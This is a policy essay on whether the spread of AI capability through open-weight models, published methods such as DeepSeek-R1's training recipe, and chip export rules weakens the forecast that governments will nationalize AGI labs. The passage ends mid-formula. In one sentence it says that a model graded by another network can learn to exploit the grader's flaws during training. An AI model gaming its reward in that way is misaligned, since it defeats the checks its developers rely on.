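# Capability diffusion and open-weight models as an objection to the forecast that governments will nationalize AGI development

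## The takeover forecast and the objection from diffusion

Some writers forecast that governments will take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. The forecast usually concerns the United States, where private companies do most of the leading work. A common objection is that a takeover would achieve little, because the capability spreads beyond the companies a government could seize. Writers on technology call this spread from the first developer to others "diffusion". Other firms are close behind, some developers give their models away, and research methods spread too.

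The frontier is the highest level of capability any AI model has reached at a given time. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near that level. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* counts only three or four such organizations and likens them to heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity and gas turbines on a large scale. The membership of this group changes, though. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a case against nationalization from the think tank R Street, points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading firms.

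Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A model is closed if its developer keeps the file and sells access to the model as a service, and open-weight if the developer puts the file up for download. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Someone with the file can run and modify the model, but needs to know the training methods to build a better one. Training also takes compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. Developers measure the compute used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the chips occupy buildings and draw electricity, compute is much harder to copy or hide than a file.

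### From reporting duties to ownership

Nationalization in the strict sense means that a state takes ownership or direct command of the developers. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), a paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a gradual increase of state control over labs that stay in private hands. It lists thirteen groups of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. Control over staff ranges from security clearances to conscription. Financial control ranges from a minority stake, through a "golden share" (a share that carries a veto over major decisions), to a full buyout, for which the paper's precedent is the American railway company Conrail in 1976.

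Cheng and Katzke expected Washington to use these measures one after another as its security worries grew, and to treat outright ownership as a last resort. None of their reasons involved diffusion. Several labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose other business depends on the labs' work. A seizure would face strong legal and political resistance, and American officials tend to believe that private competition is why their country leads. Cheng and Katzke also thought that lighter measures would meet most of the government's security needs.

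Ownership and control can also be separate, as one of the authors remarked in the discussion under *Soft Nationalization*. The American government, for example, paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel's common stock and received no seat on the board. When TIME asked President Trump about similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Such a stake would give the government less say over a model's release than a licensing rule would.

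The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) therefore focuses on who has custody of a model, who may release it and who has the final say over its use, rather than on who owns it. It expects the United States to start with reporting and testing, then require official permission for certain training runs and releases, and later move to classified development with priority access for the state. It expects hard nationalization to become a serious option only if those stages disappoint the government or a crisis breaks out.

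The diffusion objection applies to most of this range. A reporting duty, a release licence and a buyout all bind only companies within the state's legal reach, so a developer outside it can ignore all three.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known version of the forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. He released his book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). The forecast appears in *IV. The Project*. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* critiques the manuscript's assumptions.

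In rough outline, the forecast is that models keep improving in large steps until one does something frightening, such as helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems on its own. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) will soon follow. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in Washington start to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. By late 2026, 2027 or 2028, the project is under way. The leading labs have merged "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are in the original), Congress has appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers has moved to a secure site.

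Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that also included the cloud providers. He did not insist on nationalization in the strict sense. He presented his main claim as a prediction, although he spent much of the chapter arguing that nothing else could work.

More important for the objection, his project extended well beyond the labs from the start. He wanted a coalition of democracies that included Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of the chip supply chain. His model was the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work. He also wanted a broader nonproliferation regime, in which other countries, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in exchange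 for giving up their own projects and accepting limits on dangerous uses. The United States would lead this regime and enforce it where necessary.

The objection that seizing three companies in California would leave the rest of the world free to continue therefore refutes a plan that Aschenbrenner never proposed. A fair objection has to address his whole package. As of May 21, 2026, there was little sign of that package. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, finds no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition, but calls this verdict provisional because his deadlines run to 2028 and beyond.

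### Why he expected the leaders to pull away

A takeover of this sort makes most sense if the labs hold something that others lack, and Aschenbrenner thought they soon would. The security chapter of Situational Awareness argues for protecting both model weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs behind a model's training. In 2024 he considered the secrets more urgent to protect, because the labs were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI, whereas the weights of AGI did not yet exist.

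Aschenbrenner measured the value of the labs' secrets in compute. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. An outsider who lacked two years of these improvements would need ten times the compute to train an equally good model, and one who lacked four years would need a hundred times. He therefore estimated that American labs could have an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times more compute, provided they kept their methods secret. He also estimated that American export controls on chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, so he thought the labs were giving away as much through carelessness as the controls withheld.

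He had two reasons to expect methods to differ from lab to lab in future. One was that the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods openly. Until a couple of years before he wrote, labs had published nearly everything, and he thought this was why open models were "pretty good" in 2024.

The other reason was a shortage of data, which Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* calls the data wall. Meta had trained Llama 3, an open-weight model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web, contains about 30 trillion tokens after simple deduplication. Labs would therefore soon be unable to keep training on ever more web text, and they were betting on substitutes such as synthetic data and self-play, in which a model improves by practising against itself. One lab might find a method that worked while another got stuck.

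Aschenbrenner concluded that there was "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models. With clusters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, he expected two or three leading players, and open models a couple of years behind them that would spread the benefits of the technology. The size of the lead mattered to him because one to two years would leave a margin for safety work and for calming the international situation, while one to two months would mean a breakneck race with no such margin.

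Critics sometimes leave out a condition in his prediction. The American labs would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and he thought that, on the course of 2024, they would leak them within 12 to 24 months. He expected spies to carry the methods to China. This was one of his main grounds for a government project, since he believed that only a government could protect the labs against another state's intelligence service. Diffusion by theft is thus a premise of his argument, so citing it does not refute him, but diffusion by other routes is a different matter. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with foreseeing that the capability would spread but says that he got the channel wrong, because the Chinese lab DeepSeek caught up through published papers and reverse engineering. The measures that can stop a thief, such as guards, clearances and sealed rooms, do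 not prevent a competent team from repeating the work for itself.

### The premises under attack

For a takeover to give a state exclusive control of AGI, three things must hold:

1. Few firms hold the capability, and the state can reach all of them.
2. Developers outside the takeover cannot soon match it.
3. The state can stop leaks of weights and methods.

Diffusion weakens the first premise by adding more firms in more places. An American takeover would cover companies under American law, but not a lab in Hangzhou, and it would cover DeepMind's researchers in London only with British consent. A defender of the forecast can answer that the rising cost of frontier training runs will reduce the number of competitors. That is plausible for start-ups, but high costs would not exclude a rival state that is willing to pay. Aschenbrenner himself thought that China might build power plants and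 data centres faster than the United States.

The second premise is about time. Open-weight models in 2026 trail the frontier by months on most counts, while Aschenbrenner had expected years. Unlike the leader, a follower starts out knowing that a capability is possible, and it can often work out from the product which approach succeeded. A defender of the forecast can reply that today's lag was measured while labs still sell their products and publish some of their research. The lag might widen if they stopped doing so, or if AI systems began to do much of the research inside the labs.

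The third premise concerns leaks, some of which a state can prevent more easily than others. It can guard the model's weights and vet the staff, but it cannot easily stop researchers from taking good ideas elsewhere. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is the hardest to prevent because the lab sells those outputs. A government could stop it by taking the model off the market, but the lab would then lose the revenue that pays for the next model.

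*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* adds that a nuclear weapon needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states could control, whereas anyone can copy stolen weights without limit. This contrast is sound for weights and methods but weaker for compute, since advanced chips are physical objects that require enormous factories to make.

Aschenbrenner still believed the secrets could be protected. He argued that only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He also cited an example from the development of the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Germany, got it wrong, and had no published figure to check it against. The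 German project turned to heavy water, which in Aschenbrenner's account doomed it.

The story does show that withholding one number can delay a rival by years. But withholding it worked because the rival had made a mistake and nobody was around to correct it. A mistake like Bothe's would probably not last long where dozens of teams in several countries run similar experiments and many of them publish.

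### A takeover that fails is still a takeover

Even if the objection is right that no takeover could give a state exclusive control of AGI, it does not follow that governments will leave the labs alone. Officials might not realize how far the capability has spread, or they might want something besides exclusive control.

The first assumption is shaky. A government acts on what it believes about a technology, and it can be wrong about how far ahead its own companies are. Seth Herd, in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, argues that governments will want to control AGI to the extent that they believe in its potential. He looks at three earlier technologies that states tried to contain. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and that of missile technology moderately, and with cryptography they tried and failed. The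 last case is the telling one here, since the methods of encryption, like those of AI, spread as text and code. The poor prospects did not prevent the attempt. Herd expects something similar of AGI. He thinks that states have ample power within their borders, finds it much harder to see how they would stop software and techniques from spreading, and names uncontrolled proliferation as the most notable way in which control could fail. (He also allows that they may act too late.)

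Diffusion may even make an attempted takeover more likely. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that could push Washington towards harder control. News that a foreign lab had caught up might therefore prompt the government to seize American labs, even though the same news would be good evidence that a seizure could not secure a monopoly. The same analysis expects some of this to be self-reinforcing, because tighter American control over releases makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive to buyers who fear losing access.

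A government could also decline to seize labs that did hold a monopoly, for the legal, financial and ideological reasons that Cheng and Katzke gave. A year without a takeover is therefore weak evidence that officials have accepted the argument from diffusion.

### What a state might want from the labs

The second assumption, that exclusive control is the only aim, is more clearly wrong. A government might take over AI labs for at least four purposes, which differ greatly in how much they require exclusive control of the capability.

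One aim of a takeover is to deny the capability to rivals, which for the United States mostly means China. This does not require a monopoly at home, and five American companies could hold the same model without undermining the aim. But rivals must be unable to steal, buy or develop the capability, and China is very well equipped to do all three. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that centralizing development would help much. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but China would also make a greater effort. The note considers a merger more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China.

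A military lead only has to last long enough for the state to use it, even if others catch up later. Aschenbrenner thought that even a lead of months might be decisive in a conflict. The delay before others catch up therefore matters, and the disagreement is about how much.

Preventing misuse is in one way the most demanding purpose. If a model can help a small group make a biological weapon, the state must keep that ability from every such group everywhere until defences exist. A single developer anywhere could undo this by publishing the weights of an equally able model. Being ahead of other developers does not help, because the danger depends on how able a model is in absolute terms. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* similarly concludes that most of the gains from a project run by several countries depend on a monopoly on development, in law or in fact, together with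 limits on the leading country's power.

Secure access is the easiest aim to satisfy. An army that relies on a model for cyber operations or logistics wants to be sure that the supplier cannot withdraw it or forbid certain uses. It can have that assurance even if the whole world uses the same model. If anything, diffusion weakens this motive for a takeover by giving the army other suppliers, and a good enough open-weight model would remove the supplier's veto.

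Several recent calls for nationalization have little to do with exclusivity either. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Aschenbrenner had a related worry about chief executives holding something like the nuclear button. A government can put a company under public command whether or not a foreign company has caught up, though command of such a weapon is worth less when others have one too.

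### Three labs and a follower

Much depends on the lag before other developers catch up. Suppose a state seizes three labs on the day they finish a model with some dangerous and useful ability. A developer beyond the reach of that state's law matches the model L months later and publishes the weights.

If the purpose was access, the state gets it on the first day, and L is irrelevant. If the purpose was to deny the model to rivals or to prevent misuse, the takeover works for at most L months. Those months may still be valuable, for example if they are used to repair vulnerable software before attackers have a model that can exploit it. But the state gains little by seizing the labs if they would have kept the model closed and guarded it well anyway.

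If the purpose was a military lead, the state is ahead for L months, provided both sides take equally long to turn a model into working systems. The state might want to spend part of that time on safety. Aschenbrenner says a comfortable lead would allow, for example, an extra six months of research on keeping superintelligence under control. If L is 18, a state that pauses for six months still has a 12-month lead. If L is 6, it has no lead left, and if L is 2, the outsider overtakes it four months before the pause ends.

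The gap may not stay at L after the seizure, however. If progress is measured in months at the old pace, and the seized labs now advance at a rate r and the outsider at a rate q, where 1 is the old pace for both, then the gap after t months is L + (r − q)t. The rate r could be above or below 1. In its note on a single Western project, Forethought expects pooled compute to speed the work up, and bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas to slow it down, but does not claim to know which effect is larger.

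Suppose the lead L is 6 months and security rules slow the labs to nine tenths of their old pace, a slowdown that Aschenbrenner thought worth accepting. If the outsider keeps its old pace, the gap shrinks to 4.8 months after one year and disappears after five. But if the outsider had been relying on the labs' papers and model outputs, and losing them slows it to six tenths of its old pace, the gap grows to 9.6 months after one year. The two cases differ only in q, the share of the outsider's progress that had come from the labs.

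## DeepSeek-R1 and the spread of research methods

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a follower's progress comes from the labs ahead of it, but DeepSeek-R1 is unusually well documented. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI showed that such a model was possible. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published its own along with the weights.

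### What OpenAI showed in September 2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In these steps they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on AIME, a mathematics competition for the best American high-school students. With one attempt per question, the company's older model GPT-4o solved 9.3 percent of the 2024 problems, o1-preview solved 44.6 percent, and the full o1, not yet released, solved 74.4 percent.

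A competitor could learn a fair amount from the announcement. OpenAI disclosed that it had applied reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good results, to the chain of thought on a large scale. The o1 system card, published the same day, repeated this (OpenAI, 2024). Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. But OpenAI did not name its algorithm, explain how it scored the answers or describe the training questions. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary. One of its stated reasons was "competitive advantage", since a rival could have trained its own model on the raw chains.

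### The published recipe

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did it. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that the company had already trained on general text, and improved it with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in an earlier paper. The algorithm repeats four steps:

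1. The model receives a question and produces a group of different answers, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program scores every answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code against tests. A correct mathematical answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
3. The program compares each score with the average of the group.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

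The third step uses a simple formula. If the group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread.

If the model gives four answers and only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four are right, each right answer gets only 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A right answer therefore changes the model more on a hard question, where right answers are rare, than on an easy one. If all four answers are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method only works on a base model that already gets some answers right.

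The algorithm keeps training stable in two ways. It ignores any increase in an answer's probability beyond a set limit in a single update, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which the team replaced from time to time.

An older algorithm, PPO, also trains a second model, usually as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO uses the group average instead. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main attraction was that it needed less computing power and was easier to run.

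### The R1-Zero experiment

To see how far this loop would go by itself, the team first trained a model called R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions. They prompted it only to reason before answering. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The team didn't use another neural network to grade the answers, because a model can learn to exploit the grader's flaws during long training. They also left out mathematical proofs, which a program could not easily grade.

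At the start of training, R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of the AIME 2024 problems. By the end, according to the January preprint, it solved 71.0 percent, or 86.7 percent when the most common of 64 answers counted. The peer-reviewed version, published in Nature in September 2025, gives 77.9 percent for single answers. Depending on the version, R1-Zero came close to or slightly passed the score OpenAI announced for o1. During training it began to write longer chains of thought without being told to, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

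DeepSeek's base model may have been trained on some of the test questions. The team removed passages that matched test questions word for word but concedes that this filter misses paraphrases. However, the mathematics questions used for reinforcement learning all came from competitions before 2023, so R1-Zero cannot have learned the 2024 answers during that stage, which is when its score rose.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages. To address this in R1, the team began with a few thousand cleaned-up examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. They then trained the base model on about 800,000 selected examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, against 79.2 percent for the December version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores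 from OpenAI's own reports because researchers in mainland China had trouble accessing the model.

R1 had caught up with o1 mainly in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1 percent and o1 scored 47.0 percent. R1 was also about four points behind on graduate-level science questions.

### What the training cost

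Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. This covers only the steps that turned the base model into a reasoning model. Guo and colleagues break it down by hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip that American rules have barred from sale to China since 2023:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
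| Creating the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The base model had cost about another $6 million, according to Scientific American. Neither figure includes salaries, and the table leaves out trial runs on a smaller model, which the team did on older A100 chips.

The reasoning stage therefore cost about a twentieth as much as the base model. A developer that already has a strong base model can add reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars once it knows how. A state would find spending on that scale very hard to detect, let alone prevent. It could more easily control the expensive parts, which are the base model and the chips.

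### How the method could have travelled

Apart from theft, a method can reach other developers through publication, staff who change employers, or rediscovery by people who know the result is possible.

There is strong evidence that publication spread R1's methods, at least after January 2025. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models might owe something to R1. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the Nature paper and works at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, described researchers applying the methods to existing models and to fields beyond mathematics and coding. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) now describes R1's training stage by stage.

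Guo and colleagues also reported two methods that had not worked well enough at scale. One rewarded each step of the reasoning separately, and the other used a tree search like the one behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. A team that reads this can skip months of work, or at least knows where the difficulties are.

DeepSeek had itself drawn on published work, some of it American. Its GRPO algorithm is a simplified form of PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, when the company was still open about its methods. A government that nationalized OpenAI today could not make that paper secret.

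The R1 paper contains almost no information about staff movement. Its author list marks those who have since left the team, but not where they went or where anyone had worked before. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner repeats a story from friends that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. That is hearsay about recruitment, and it does not concern DeepSeek. Still, of the ways research methods spread, staff movement is the one a government takeover would affect most directly, because Aschenbrenner's security plan would give researchers much less freedom to leave. That restriction would not apply to researchers who had never worked for an American lab.

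Rediscovery fits the dates well. Guo and colleagues name o1 as the model they were trying to match and credit it with showing that longer chains of thought improve results. They knew the goal was reachable and that reinforcement learning was part of how to reach it. But DeepSeek's researchers had been publishing on reinforcement learning for reasoning since 2023, so o1 may only have confirmed a choice they had already made. The paper doesn't show whether they would have made the same choice without o1.

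Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI, though it acknowledged that the base model's web text would have contained some AI-generated material. Outsiders cannot fully check this because DeepSeek has not released its training data. Sun found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall could not be completely sure, but told Scientific American that other labs' attempts at replication suggest that the recipe works without copying. That evidence matters more to the diffusion objection than DeepSeek's own conduct, because it indicates that other labs don't need OpenAI's outputs even if DeepSeek used them.

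### Did secrecy preserve the lead?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner listed reinforcement learning among the breakthroughs that would overcome AI's shortage of data, and he thought America could still keep them from China. Within eight months, DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had published a working reinforcement learning method.

Keeping the method secret gave OpenAI an advantage for about four months after the announcement. Its full head start was longer, since it must have had the method for some time before the announcement, but outsiders do not know how much longer. Four months is well short of the one to two years that Aschenbrenner wanted as a margin for safety.

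He could answer that OpenAI had given away the main idea. But his own secrecy plan protected the implementation details and accepted that the general idea would be more widely known. OpenAI did keep the details secret, and DeepSeek worked out its own, so in this case, at least, lacking those details did not hold others back.

Other methods may not spread this fast. R1's training method is simple, and the more complicated approaches that DeepSeek tried failed. A breakthrough that depended on dozens of fiddly adjustments or a large private dataset might take much longer to repeat. Reinforcement learning with automatic marking also needs tasks whose answers a program can check, which excludes much of what people would want from AGI.

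### A project that announces nothing

OpenAI had a product to sell, so it had to reveal that reasoning models worked. A secret government project would have no customers and could keep its results to itself. Rivals would then not know which of several expensive research directions to pursue, or whether any of them would work. On this view, R1 shows how fast a follower can move after a public announcement, but is little evidence of how fast it would move without one.

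I think this is the best answer a defender of the takeover has. It gains some force because researchers inside a closed project could keep reading everyone else's papers, including DeepSeek's, while publishing nothing themselves.

Several groups, however, were already working on reasoning before o1 appeared, using step-by-step rewards, reinforcement learning and search. Guo and colleagues cite this work and note that none of it had matched o1. Without OpenAI's announcement, one of these groups would probably have taken longer to find the right combination, but with many teams trying a handful of ideas, a delay of many years seems unlikely. Aschenbrenner's graphite story is also of little help here, because both sides already knew about nuclear fission, and Fermi withheld a measurement rather than the news that a bomb might be possible.

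Secrecy of this kind also requires the strict form of nationalization. Under soft nationalization the labs would still sell their models, and competitors would learn from every launch what can be done. Even a fully secret project would reveal something once the state used its model openly, for instance to impress an adversary.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI published o1's test scores, safety results and general type of training, but withheld the algorithm, the data and the raw reasoning. According to Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, the leading labs were still keeping their methods secret in July 2026. In *Public Intelligence*, he argues that this secrecy has harmed engineering, because machine learning advances fastest when everyone can rerun everyone else's work. His example is ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In less than a year, good models for it went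 from something only Google could train to something people could build on a desktop computer.

DeepSeek, by contrast, published more over time. The January preprint explained the algorithm and the stages of training, and the Nature version added the settings, the make-up of the training questions and the costs. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to undergo peer review. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* called the company's willingness to let outside scientists examine its models "a rarity for an AI company".

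DeepSeek was thus still publishing its methods in detail in September 2025, but not its training data. Recht considers the data the hard part and wants future open models to come with their code and training text as well as their weights. A rival with R1's paper has to assemble its own questions and answers, which takes time and money but no secret knowledge.

DeepSeek's publishing habits do not establish what other Chinese developers will do. Publishing helps a company that is behind attract researchers and benefit from outsiders' improvements, while giving away little that the leader lacks. These incentives weaken as the company catches up. A Chinese lab that reached the frontier first might keep its methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1.

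## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and control of chips

Both stages of R1's training needed Nvidia chips, so a state that cannot keep methods secret might try to control the chips instead. In January 2025 the United States adopted worldwide chip controls, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, but dropped them in May before companies had to comply. The rule's text shows in unusual detail which parts of AI a government thought it could keep from spreading.

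### Why chips are easier to control than models

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasoning in the rule. The design and code of an advanced model are often public, or a competitor can work them out, but training the weights takes several months and thousands of chips, which can't be copied like files.

Few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of those that AI developers use, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. All three companies depend on American technology to some degree, so the US government can set conditions on their business abroad.

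The finished chips are concentrated too. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to build and run frontier models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Heim and others, 2025) put the American share at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, in a dataset that covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of world capacity. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in that dataset, up from 40 percent in 2019. The largest American owners include Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI. Some of them are frontier labs, and others rent capacity to frontier labs.

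### Quotas for most of the world

The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, arguing that even small numbers of advanced chips could help Chinese military and intelligence services. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. In December 2024 it added more types of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. The new rule covered sales of large numbers of chips to the rest of the world. BIS noted that Chinese companies had been buying chips there through foreign subsidiaries.

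The bureau measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip at the time, comes to about 15,800. The rule sorted countries into three groups:

| Destination | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Generally no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow the rules |
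| Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | Licences up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Macau, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Refusal in nearly all cases |

Countries in the middle group had several ways to get more chips. A government that gave Washington security assurances could double its quota. A single buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A data-centre company that passed an official review received a separate quota in each country where it had approval, and this quota rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose the figures so that these companies would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed for the most advanced models.

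American companies with approval to build around the world had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the partner group. If the rule had lasted, it would have kept much of the world's training capacity where the US government could take it over, although this was not a stated reason for the rule.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, lists security conditions for approved data centres that give an idea of what physical control involves. Owners had to report the chips at each facility twice a year. Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless an alarm system could bring a response within 15 minutes. If model weights could leak through a connection within six months, the owner had to reduce that connection to a narrow,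 monitored interface.

### Closed weights and the moving threshold

The rule also restricted the export of model weights in a way no earlier American export control had. A developer needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and could expect a refusal unless the weights were going to a partner country or a company from one. The requirement also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to American rules, so a Gulf company that trained such a model on Nvidia hardware might have needed American permission to send its own weights abroad.

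BIS restricted where the models' weights could be stored, but customers abroad could still use the models through apps and programming interfaces.

Published weights were exempt regardless of how much compute was used to train them. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations at the time and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. A user could train an open model further without the rule applying if the extra training stayed below 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. The data-centre conditions in AGORA's copy end with a clause that nothing in them prevents the intentional publication of weights. A developer that could not get a licence to store its weights in Brazil could therefore still publish them for everyone, including people in Brazil.

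The threshold moved with the best open model. Besides setting a fixed limit of 10^26 operations, the rule excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than were needed to match the best open model on an aggregate of common benchmarks. If someone had released an open model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have become free to export. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weaker weights when better ones were free to download.

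This was less clear for unusually efficient open models. The bureau's explanation was based on how powerful two models are, but the regulation is based on the operations "needed" to reach a capability. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the rule came out. Its base model cost $6 million to train, which at $2 a chip-hour is about 3 million chip-hours and a few times 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. If "needed" means by the best known method, a model like R1 could never raise the limit, even if it equalled closed models trained with 50 times more compute. The government dropped the rule before anyone had to settle what "needed" meant.

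On either reading, the rule was designed to control a closed model's weights only until an open model caught up, so a six-month lag would have meant roughly six months of control. BIS said that foreign developers would keep producing strong models and that controls behind the frontier would be "ineffective". The American government had accepted a good part of the diffusion objection by January 2025, and it responded by trying to control the frontier. This is some evidence against the view that officials who understand diffusion will not try to control the leading models.

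### The rescission and later policy

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the new administration announced that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised a replacement. The administration said that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries placed in the second group. It did not claim in the announcement that chips were impossible to control.

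The older restrictions on China remained, although Washington later loosened them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing Chinese orders for the H200, a stronger successor to the H100, case by case and with conditions, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The change suggests that Washington also valued sales revenue and China's dependence on American hardware, and did not put limiting Chinese labs' compute above all other goals.

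Models came under export control again in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The order was stricter than the 2025 rule in that it restricted the use of a model as well as the location of its weights. It was also narrower, because it named one company, whereas the 2025 rule would have applied to every closed model above a threshold.

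### The access effect and the performance effect

A control based on compute weakens as developers learn to do more with the same chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given capability. The performance effect lets every developer, including the leader, reach a higher capability with the compute it already has.

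Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years it needs

C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

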